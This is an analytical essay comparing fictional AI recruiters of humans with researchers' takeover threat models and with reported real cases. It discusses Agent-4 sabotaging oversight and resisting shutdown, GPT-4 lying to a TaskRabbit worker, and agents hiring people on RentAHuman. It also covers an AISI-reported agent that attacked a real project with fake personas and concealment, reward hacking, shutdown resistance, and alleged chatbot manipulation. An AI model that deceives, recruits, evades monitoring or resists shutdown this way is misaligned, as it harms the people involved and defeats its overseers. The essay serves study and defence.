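A much smaller content analysis did find a darker turn after 2020. It covered 11 feature films, the most popular from each year between 2014 and 2024 among the 186 that IMDb tags with "artificial intelligence". One researcher watched and coded them, then coded them again a week later as a check. Seven were coded as broadly positive about AI and four as anxious: *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), *Superintelligence* (2020), *Don't Look Up* (2021) and the 2023 *Mission: Impossible* film.

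One of the six films from before 2020 was anxious, compared with three of the five from 2020 onwards. If the four anxious films were spread at random across the 11 years, three or more would fall in the last five years about one time in five. The choice of films matters too. In three of the six earlier ones the AI is a superhero's assistant, which probably reflects the popularity of Marvel characters more than the public mood about computers. The study itself warns against reading a steady trend into so few films, and Stat Significant's far larger count doesn't support one either.

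### Nobody has counted the recruits

None of these studies has a category for recruitment. Noessel's "economic persuasion" is the closest, but it leaves out deception, conversion and hosts. The 11-film study combines manipulation and threat in one code, so a machine that tricks people gets the same label as one that shoots them. It applies that code to *Age of Ultron* but doesn't record that Ultron wins over the Maximoff twins. Osawa and colleagues recorded the tasks each AI performs, but not those it gives to people. They discuss Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless*, in which humanlike machines "hack" people's minds through social cues such as gender, but they had no score for this kind of influence.

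*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, describes studies of news coverage, short stories, expert opinion and audiences. None of the studies it describes counts recruits either. The review also cites a complaint that research on AI in the media deals mainly with written news and neglects moving images. Fanlore's impression that machines working through human agents are unusual is therefore still not backed by a count.

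The table below shows what such coding could look like. It includes only stories with a recruit or a host, so it is not a representative sample, and the coding is a matter of judgement. Each row covers one recruit or group of recruits, because a machine may treat different people differently. The table omits AM because it recruits nobody.

| Work and recruit | Method | Machine's motive | What the recruit is offered | Body of its own? |
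|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The War Machines" (1966): workers | Occupies | Remove an obstacle to progress | Nothing | No |
| *Colossus* (1970): its makers | Coerces | Enforce peace | Survival | No |
| *Demon Seed* (1977): Susan Harris | Coerces, occupies | Escape life without a body | Nothing | No |
| *Neuromancer* (1984): Case, the hacker | Hires, coerces | Join with another AI | Money and a cure for his damaged nerves | No |
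| *Neuromancer*: Corto | Occupies | Join with another AI | Nothing | No |
| *The Matrix* (1999): Cypher | Hires | Defeat the rebels | Simulated wealth and comfort | Yes |
| *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003): Bane | Occupies | Spread itself | Nothing | No |
| *Mass Effect* (2007): Saren | Hires, occupies | Wipe out civilisations | Survival | Yes |
| *Eagle Eye* (2008): Jerry and Rachel | Coerces, deceives | Remove the country's leaders | Escape from arrest; a child's life | No |
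| *Person of Interest* (2011–16): people working for a hostile AI | Hires, coerces | Total control, to stop terrorism | Pay | No |
| *Mass Effect 3* (2012): the Illusive Man | Occupies | Wipe out civilisations | Nothing, though he expects power | Yes |
| *Ex Machina* (2014): the young programmer | Deceives | Escape | Affection | Yes |
| *Age of Ultron* (2015): the twins | Deceives | Wipe out humanity | Revenge | Yes |
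| *Age of Ultron*: Helen Cho | Occupies | Wipe out humanity | Nothing | Yes |
| *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017): Sylens | Hires | Wipe the planet clean | Knowledge | No |
| *Horizon Zero Dawn*: the Eclipse | Deceives, converts | Wipe the planet clean | A dark power's favour | No |
| *Upgrade* (2018): Grey | Deceives, occupies | Become human | Movement and revenge | No |
| *Star Trek: Discovery* (2019): Leland | Occupies | Become fully conscious | Nothing | No |

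Half of the 18 rows involve occupation, but that proportion would fall if the table had fewer stories about hosts. Only two rows include an offer of ordinary money, perhaps because wages make a dull motive for a character. To find out whether either pattern holds more widely, a researcher would have to choose films without regard to their plots and have at least two people code every recruit.

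## How researchers think an AI could recruit people

When researchers describe how a rogue AI might get human help, payment is one of the first methods they mention, and blackmail and lies usually come next. In fiction, few recruits work for ordinary wages. Researchers also have to explain why machines with all sorts of goals would recruit people, whereas a screenwriter can give one machine a grudge.

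### The argument in steps

Most versions of the argument have the same four steps.

1. An AI system comes to pursue a goal that its makers did not intend.
2. The goal is easier to reach with money, computing power, access to other systems and protection from shutdown.
3. Getting those things takes some physical action, or a legal identity that can sign a lease, and software has neither hands nor legal standing.
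4. People have both, and some of them will help if the AI approaches them in the right way.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by a small group of forecasters, gives an unusually detailed account of how an AI's goals could go wrong. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a system called Agent-4 mostly to succeed at hard tasks and only a little to be honest. Except in a narrow area where somebody can check the answers, the training rewards claims that merely look honest as well as honest ones. Agent-4 ends up caring about finishing tasks and advancing AI research. It treats everything else as a constraint, much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations.

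The scenario also describes how a model could come to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. At first the model gathers resources or flatters people because it has reasoned that this will make it a better assistant. Repeating that reasoning takes computation, so further training gradually removes it and leaves the habit. The forecasters call this their best guess and acknowledge that researchers don't agree on what goals such systems would have.

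An AI would not need to hate people to do any of this. Eden (2016) concludes in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, that the danger lies in indifference, and that almost all careful writers on the subject reject the malevolent machine of films. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that because resources help with any goal, a very intelligent system will disempower whoever is in its way, whatever it feels about them. Agent-4 cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. AM, by contrast, keeps five people alive in order to torment them.

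An AI wouldn't need to be conscious to recruit people, either. A chess program protects its queen because it wins more games with a queen than without one, and nobody thinks it has feelings about the piece. Similarly, an AI that hired a courier would need a good model of what couriers want, but no experiences of its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argue that an AI without a body could get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison shows that a person can direct others through messages alone, but a jailed boss already has a gang, a reputation and relatives on the outside,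 and an AI starting from nothing would have to build the equivalent.

A rogue AI might already have loyal users, though. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, partly to replace it with one that flattered people less, large numbers of users demanded it back. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the model had won this loyalty without trying to, and ask what a clever system could do on purpose. Breaking the law for an AI is a much bigger step than complaining about losing it, but the episode shows that some people become attached to an AI before it asks them for anything.

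### From one helper to a population of machines

In the best-known early scenario, an AI needs only one recruit. Yudkowsky (2008) described it in a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, an appeal for ideas on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes it at length. The AI makes a scientific breakthrough that would let it manufacture things at a tiny scale, but first somebody must carry out one simple physical task. The AI looks for at least one person on the internet who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story". The recruit does not have to be skilled, important or even aware that an AI is involved.

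In this scenario, recruiting people is far easier than making the breakthrough. If only one person in 100,000 would agree to an odd request, an AI that approached a million people could expect ten helpers. Any of the other 999,990 might tell someone about the request, so the scenario works best if it seems too dull to mention. Yudkowsky's estimate of how much help an AI would need has hardly changed since. In the 2025 supplement, he and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of human assistants.

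The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave persuasion a larger role in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom lists social manipulation among the "cognitive superpowers" that an AI far more intelligent than people might have. The AI could use it to win human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it, or persuade governments and organisations to do what it wanted. Bostrom's AI can therefore recruit people who would be on their guard, which the AI in the early Yudkowsky scenario doesn't need to do. Bostrom's account relies more on the assumption that the right words could persuade almost anyone, though greater intelligence might not help much with a person who refuses to talk.

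Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without such superpowers. He imagines a company developing a system that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Because training the system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the company could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff at the time, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

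These copies would still depend on computers that people could switch off, so Karnofsky thinks they would need property of their own. Human allies could rent it for them, and the authorities would struggle to detect it because a person would officially own or lease the property. The AIs could win allies through deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. Such a promise resembles Saren's bargain in *Mass Effect*, though Karnofsky allows that the AIs might mean to keep it.

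Karnofsky's estimate depends on a forecast that human-level AI will arrive around 2036, and on a particular ratio between the costs of training and running it. *AI 2027* describes fewer copies, with 300,000 instances of Agent-4 each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, equivalent to the labour of about 15 million people. Either number could write to a great many potential recruits. Both arguments assume that the copies would work together. Karnofsky deliberately leaves aside why they would want to attack anyone and considers only whether they could win.

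### When going rogue would pay

In a 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, argues that many writers skip too many steps between "power would be useful to this AI" and "this AI will seek power". He includes some of his own earlier work in this criticism.

In Carlsmith's framework, the AI must first be an agent that makes plans, carries them through, and knows enough about the world to notice that going rogue is an option. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for power to be useful. A system that must finish a coding task in ten minutes, for example, has no time to break into extra computers, let alone find and brief a human accomplice.

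Going rogue must also look better than behaving. Carlsmith separates how good the AI's best honest option is, how much it wants what success would bring, how much it minds what it would have to do along the way, and how much it dislikes the prospect of failure. The chance of success matters too. One rough way to write this down is to let *p* be that chance, *S* the value of success, *F* the value of failure, *C* the AI's reluctance about the methods, and *A* the value of its best honest alternative. Going rogue pays when

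*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *C* > *A*

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values the stolen money at 100, getting caught at −400, and carrying on with her job at 20. If she has no scruples and a 90% chance of getting away with it, theft is worth 50 to her, more than her job, so she steals. At 80%, theft is worth 0, so she doesn't. Scruples worth more than 30 would stop her even at 90%.

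Carlsmith uses this framework to explain why older arguments for AI takeover seem so strong. They tend to involve a system so powerful that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to worry about failure and can avoid any method it dislikes, so even a slight preference for controlling the world would be enough to make it try. If success is less certain, the details of what the AI wants and fears start to matter, and the argument gets weaker. *AI 2027* describes a very powerful system, and Yudkowsky's early scenario relies on one extraordinary invention, so both are closer to the case where takeover is easy. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related criticism of mathematical results that other writers cite as evidence that AI systems would seek power.

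Each person an AI recruits adds to its risk of exposure, because any of them could talk. If every recruit had a 95% chance of keeping quiet, independently of the rest, 20 of them would all stay quiet only about 36% of the time. Deception lowers this risk as well as winning the AI help, because a recruit who thinks he is running an errand for a small business has nothing to report. Training could also affect which methods an AI uses. A developer may have trained a system hard against threatening people, which could make it less likely to use blackmail but no less likely to hire somebody.

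The same calculation suggests ways to prevent recruitment. Carlsmith distinguishes between shaping what an AI wants and shaping the options it has. He notes that societies do both with people by teaching children that crime is wrong and making crime difficult. Checks on who is behind a payment or a rental contract would be a way to limit an AI's options. Carlsmith thinks it may well be possible to stop any single system from becoming overwhelmingly powerful, but only with help from other powerful AIs, which might themselves go rogue or join forces.

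### Scenarios from 2025 and 2026

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes little effort to recruit anyone. It doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility, including for the company's cybersecurity. It mostly does its assigned work, quietly sabotages research that might expose it, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain pays its staff to keep the machines running. They know they are working with an AI but don't know its goal. When some of them find warning signs and propose shutting it down, the leadership hesitates because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

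In the more hopeful of *AI 2027*'s two endings, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, has since admitted that it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, Agent-4 fights back, and its plan centres on recruitment. It first lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's leading AI. After the American government orders its shutdown, it puts its files on the internet for anyone to run, then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries.

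Agent-4's letter tries to recruit the leaders by claiming that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It concedes that they have reason to distrust it, but says they have more reason to distrust Washington. It offers military and technological help, and promises that they can watch everything it does and switch it off at any time. For leaders who might be tempted, it adds that its abilities could also serve their personal and political interests. The United States competes by offering to share 15% of its AI computing power among countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen governments refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4 for small tasks, and some later put it in charge of weapons.

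Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they negotiate with the leading American AI instead and end up with three-quarters of outer space between them. In Carlsmith's terms, their chance of success is low and the honest, or at least peaceful, alternative is very good. Kokotajlo found the pace of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises.

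SuperSummary's study guide to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* outlines a scenario in which a company named Galvanic trains a reasoning model called Sable. The story ends in human extinction after a global pandemic that comes in several waves. The video channel AI in Context retold it in a 40-minute film. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written by the film's makers, explains that they cut some plot turns to save time and made Sable more like existing systems.

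### People who use AI to seize power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the opposite danger, in which a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company uses obedient AI to take over a country. Even a dictator now needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Machines that could replace them all would remove that check on power. The ruler could then discard the supporters who had made the coup possible, even the closest allies.

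In a recruitment story, an AI needs people to carry out its plans, whereas the Forethought report describes a would-be dictator who no longer needs followers. The more physical work robots can do, the less either one needs human help. If capable robots become plentiful, recruitment by AI might turn out to be a passing problem, but a rogue AI could still be dangerous because it could act without people.

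The two dangers can also be hard to tell apart. Davidson and colleagues point out that a plotter might rely on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the machines took power for themselves. The plotter would then have been the machines' recruit all along, much like the Illusive Man, who thinks he is about to control the Reapers. Alex Kastner wrote a scenario in which a company head rises to power with the help of a loyal AI. Kastner first planned to have the company head stage a military coup, but replaced it with a gradual political rise, reasoning that an AI able to defeat the army could probably take power by subtler means.

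### How fiction and threat models compare

| | Recruitment stories | Researchers' scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Revenge, rule, escape, becoming human | Whatever goal the training happened to produce |
| Method | Occupation, threats, lies, some hiring | Pay, blackmail, lies, persuasion |
| What the recruit is offered | Something personal, such as revenge or a cure | Money, technology, good treatment later |
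| What the recruit knows | Usually finds out the truth | Perhaps nothing, then or later |
| The host | A human body or mind | A company's or government's computers |

Fiction and threat models agree most about how an AI would recruit people. The hired hacker in *Neuromancer*, the blackmailed mother in *Eagle Eye* and the infatuated programmer in *Ex Machina* could all appear in a researcher's scenario with few changes. Eden, who is critical of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, singles out *Ex Machina* and *2001* for their subtler and more rational machines. Devotion also appears in both. The Eclipse worships HADES, and the users who wanted GPT-4o back were attached to a chatbot that flattered them.

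The promise of future power also carries over from fiction, where those who accept it usually lose out. In the 2026 scenario, authoritarian governments make a bargain that resembles Saren's and fails in much the same way. They learn too late that the AIs they relied on have betrayed them, and a world government led by the United States takes their place.

Researchers' threat models almost never treat revenge as the machine's motive, because researchers try to explain AI conduct without human feelings. But revenge could easily motivate a recruit. An AI that looked for people with a grudge against its developer would be copying what Ultron does with the Maximoff twins, and researchers who list only pay, threats and tricks may be overlooking an easy method. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 does something similar when it plays on other countries' resentment of the United States.

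Possession has no real counterpart, as the scenario writers describe no way for software to take over an unwilling person's body. Kastner mentions the possibility of "mind-hacking" but leaves it out of the scenario. The 2026 scenario uses the word "hosts" for governments that run Agent-4 on their own computers. These governments still make their own decisions and are free, at least at first, to switch the machine off, which Bane and Corto can't do.

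In fiction, the AI also often needs one particular person. Jerry Shaw is recruited to open his twin's biometric lock, and STEM has Asha murdered and Grey paralysed in order to get Grey's body. Films need a main character, so writers give the AI a reason to want that person. In most threat models, one recruit is as good as another, and if somebody refuses, the AI tries someone else. A real plan would therefore be harder to stop than a film plot, because one person's refusal would achieve very little.

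Recruits in films usually discover what they are working for because the ending depends on it, but the helper in Yudkowsky's early scenario may never find out. A reader who expects a revelation could therefore miss a real case of recruitment that looked like an ordinary odd job.

### Critics of the literal reading

*Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) argues that science fiction tells human dramas and should not be used as a forecast. Writers invent an AI to suit the drama. An all-powerful computer such as Control in *Star Trek: Discovery* represents the helplessness of individuals before large institutions, and Ava in *Ex Machina* is a way to raise questions about how men treat women. People who take these machines literally get a false idea of what AI can do and overlook how companies and governments already use it, for example to score, nudge and watch people.

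In a reading of *Ex Machina*, Hermann accepts that an AI trained on vast records of human behaviour might manipulate people, but thinks the real danger is software that secretly manipulates them in the interests of other people. Hermann warns that treating the machine as the manipulator excuses its owners. That warning is fair, but it doesn't rule out manipulation by the AI itself, because a system built for a company's profit can still do things the company never wanted.

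The article's sharpest criticism is of films that claim to teach science. In *Ghost in the Machine*, made with two Cambridge research institutes, a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a researcher into letting it out. Hermann objects that casting a child hides the fact that people make AI systems. A similar objection could apply to dramatised threat models such as the film about Sable, because viewers may remember the character better than the argument.

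Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that today's warnings about rogue AI come from fiction that scientists mistook for evidence, and traces the fear to a misreading of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, a society destroys nearly three centuries' worth of inventions for fear that machines will evolve and take over. Butler later explained that he had meant to show how a false analogy can seem convincing. But Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, cited the novel in 1951 when he predicted that machines would eventually take control. His wartime colleague I. J. Good, who wrote about "ultraintelligent" machines in the 1960s, recommended taking science fiction seriously.

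Heffernan thinks the mistake does damage because it draws money and attention to imaginary machines while the industry uses up resources and the climate gets worse. She suggests that people in the industry make this mistake because they can't face the harm they are doing, so they transfer their guilt to a machine that might one day do harm. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warns that a smarter machine would be good at manipulation because it had learned from us. Heffernan takes this warning as a sign of what Hinton thinks intelligence is.

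An idea can come from a comic novel and still be right. Turing's prediction depends on whether machines can outthink people and whether their goals can go wrong, not on what Butler meant by the mangle. Similarly, even if everyone who worries about AI did so out of displaced guilt, they could still be right. Heffernan's demand for evidence is a stronger objection, since the public warnings in 2023 offered much less of it than climate scientists could.

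Expert opinion had shifted by May 2023. In the interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, almost all the specialists thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. But by May 2023, Heffernan reports, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a public statement comparing the risk from AI to nuclear war and pandemics. Their signatures show how seriously they took the danger, but not how an AI would recruit people.

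### Threat models as stories

Other critics say that the threat models are themselves fiction. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked for takeover scenarios, a commenter replied that it was asking for "scary stories". The commenter wrote that a serious analysis would begin with a couple of pages on the available technology, what the AI runs on and what it wants. Others suspected that the institute wanted material for persuading people. The appeal had given that as one of its reasons, since a concrete picture of disaster is probably more motivating than an abstract argument.

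Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, another part of their book's supplement. They chose their scenario because it was "plausible and easy to write", and they accept that every added detail is another chance to be wrong. They think a realistic account would be less convincing, because the real future will be full of odd details that no editor would accept. They argue that the story only illustrates the book's arguments, and that it hardly matters which of Sable's many options it follows because almost all of them end the same way.

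That defence works only for readers who already accept that almost every path leads to disaster. One story can't show this, and neither could a hundred by the same two writers, because they would choose which paths to describe. Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and predict that it will rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The challenge is fair, but a doubter could reply that the person predicting extinction should bear more of the burden of proof.

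The AI Futures Project goes further, stating that its goal for *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy. Its forecasters ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people and offered prizes for rival scenarios. They also had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite the text to make it more engaging, which helps readers but may also make the events seem more likely than they are. The predictions are at least dated, so people can check later who was right. The forecasters have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers five scenarios that need only be possible, because they are meant to help governments test whether a policy would work in each.

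### Which steps researchers can test

Researchers can already look for modest forms of unintended goals. *AI 2027* cites an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the system that graded them and were caught partly because they wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. Nobody intended this behavior, though it falls well short of a lasting ambition. Researchers can also test whether models protect their ability to finish a task. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the page that accompanies the film about Sable, lists an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models resisted shutdown because they had unfinished tasks. Other researchers have seen models try blackmail in staged tests.

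Carlsmith's framework suggests a more precise experiment. Researchers could vary a model's chance of getting caught, the reward for cheating and the quality of the honest alternative, then check whether its behaviour changes as the framework predicts. The results could mislead researchers, however, because a model may realise it is being tested. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 recognises tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and it behaves well until they are over.

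People's willingness to help is easier to study because it doesn't require a dangerous AI. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes a website where software hires people for errands, so anyone can observe the hiring step. Blackmail and deception are harder to study, because no ethics committee would let researchers actually blackmail volunteers. A study of harmless errands also can't show how many people would keep helping once the requests became suspicious, or how many would call the police.

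Nobody can test in advance whether a group of recruits would be enough for an AI to take over. The closest substitute is a tabletop exercise, in which people play the governments, the companies and the AI. It can reveal a step the planners forgot, but the person playing the AI relies on a human idea of what would persuade the others.

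## Real cases of people acting for AI systems

In a tabletop exercise, people have to guess how others would respond to an AI's requests. A few real cases now exist, but the evidence for them ranges from job listings that anyone can count to one side's claims in a lawsuit.

### Hiring

The best-known early case comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes how the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment,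 and the worker solved the puzzle.

GPT-4 did less of this alone than people retelling the story tend to assume. It couldn't operate a browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions, and also gave it some hints. The testers wanted to see whether it could get help, so it wasn't defying them by asking. Overall, they found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. But nobody had told it to lie, and its lie worked even though the worker had guessed the truth.

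Three years later, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) could hire people without a researcher clicking the buttons for them. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents search for workers, post jobs and hold the pay in escrow. Within two weeks it reported 4.8 million visits and 539,000 registered workers. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February.

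The site's records show that 99 of the 303 listings, or 32.7%, came through channels built for software, and that only 28 accounts posted those 99. The other 204 came through the ordinary web pages. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound on the share posted by software, because a program that drives a web browser looks like a person in the records. But the figure could also overstate the share that an AI posted on its own initiative, because a person can write a script that posts jobs or tell an agent exactly what to ask for.

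Some accounts were clearly automated. One posted 20 listings under three names, including "Claude", typically 28 seconds apart. Another system told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's computer, a mistake more likely from a program than a person. Neither detail shows who decided the jobs needed doing.

Many of the jobs were too ordinary for a film plot. One job from an automated system was to ring a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another, from an account named "Clawdia", was to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, lists other tasks from the site, including tasting a food product and assessing a high school in Haiti.

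In one listing, an account called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, gave precise dimensions and explained, "I need a body." The fictional AIs Proteus IV and STEM want much the same thing. Thirty-one people applied for the job. Mehta and Deshkumar think the technical detail and the speed of posting are consistent with an AI having written the listing, but they are also consistent with a science fiction fan telling a chatbot to write in character. The same 303 listings include two jokes priced at about a million dollars.

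Mehta and Deshkumar separately read all the listings and agreed closely on which were abusive. They sorted these into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about people and places, social media manipulation, bypassing login checks, and referral fraud. The classes add up to 35 listings, but elsewhere the paper counts 51, so the abusive share is about 12% or 17%, depending on the count. Both figures are lower than the one for Freelancer.com, an ordinary site where people hire people. Earlier research cited in the paper found that about 30% of jobs there involved abuse. The early RentAHuman data give no reason to think that AI employers ask for worse things than human ones.

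The median of $25 per worker covers all listings, including honest ones, though the abstract presents it as the price of these abuses. An AI with a modest budget could afford any of the abuses, since the median price by class ranged from $1 for following a social media account to $60 an hour for impersonating somebody at work.

Workers could not tell who was hiring them. Each listing had a field for the type of poster, and it read "human" in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 that came through the software channels. GPT-4 had to invent an impairment to hide that it was an AI, but an agent on RentAHuman could leave the default label in place. Workers paid a few dollars to phone a library also had little reason to wonder who had posted the job.

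Few of those who signed up got any work. The paper's figures conflict, but workers had filled between about 100 and 300 of the 12,049 places on offer. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the two researchers applied for a job that required following an Instagram page, followed it, sent proof, and never heard back. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many posters collect the work at the application stage and then disappear. One trial can't establish that, and a new marketplace would have many unfilled jobs anyway. If they are right, the workers' position is somewhat like that of Cypher and Saren, who had to serve first and trust the other side to reward them.

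According to the study, the only adversary it observed directly is a person who uses the software channels to automate fraud. The evidence that an agent exceeded its user's instructions is only suggestive. An account named after Cursor, an AI coding tool, posted seven programming and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor, and the programmer may not have known. If so, this would be a real case of an AI hiring people without its user's knowledge, although the jobs were harmless.

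*The AI Criminal Mastermind* goes further and argues, contrary to earlier legal writing, that AI agents can commit physical crimes by hiring people to carry them out. RentAHuman makes that easier to imagine, since each worker sees only one task, not the plan behind it. Simple checks could make such hiring harder. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules to flag listings with warning signs, such as a request to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 listings, with one false alarm. They were tested on listings Mehta and Deshkumar had already read, so they would probably miss new ones more often, and a careful poster could reword a request. Even so, such rules are the kind of limit on an AI's options that Carlsmith has in mind.

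### Pressure

In July 2026 an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model tried to pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code, though nobody had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given the agent a hacking challenge to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes how the agent moved from the simulated targets to real people.

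To solve the challenge, the agent mistakenly targeted a real open-source project on GitHub that had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a change containing harmful code. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack, because the code would reach everyone who later used the software. One of the project's maintainers, the people who look after it, had to approve the change first, so the agent researched them, created several fake people and used them to press for approval. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code.

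The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a sealed environment, where it could do no damage. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

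For this job, the agent could write the code and open the accounts without help, but it needed a person's permission. ARIIA has the same problem in *Eagle Eye*, where it needs Jerry Shaw to get past a lock that only he can open. Approving a change on a screen is barely a physical act, so this is a borderline case of recruitment. But AI systems may well need people for approvals like this more often than for carrying parcels, because much of what software can't do requires authority it doesn't have.

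ARIIA threatens Rachel's child, whereas the agent AISI describes lied and faked support from invented colleagues. The maintainer's refusal also mattered more than one person's refusal does in most threat models, although the agent tried other people, as those models predict. The only helpers it is known to have won over were other AI agents. One agent left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

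AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was normal in its tests at the time, so the agent did not have to escape from anything. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still broke the rules.

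While it worked, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was deceiving as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In October, AISI (2026) published a second investigation into how far the model's alignment was at fault. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it believed the maintainer was fictional.

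An agent on a long task cannot keep its whole history in view, so it periodically works from a summary instead. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection, or stopped and questioned it.

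After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When the researchers let it continue working, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions as evidence that it was about to hurt someone. They then inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which stopped the attack in all but 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often concluded from this that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was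 probably to finish the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

If Järviniemi and colleagues are right, the motive is much closer to that of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which is attached to finishing tasks, than to AM's hatred or STEM's wish to be human.

### Devotion

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026*. The account of what Google's chatbot, Gemini, did in the weeks before Jonathan's death is an allegation from his father's complaint.

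ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* summarises the complaint, which alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence and that they were deeply in love. It allegedly told him that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from captivity, that federal agents were investigating him, and that his father was working for a foreign intelligence service. O'Brien (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Gemini also allegedly sent him to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's main airport and leave no records or witnesses. His father alleges that Gavalas went on such missions armed, to obtain a robot body for the chatbot. The airport mission failed, and the complaint alleges that Gemini then urged him to take his own life.

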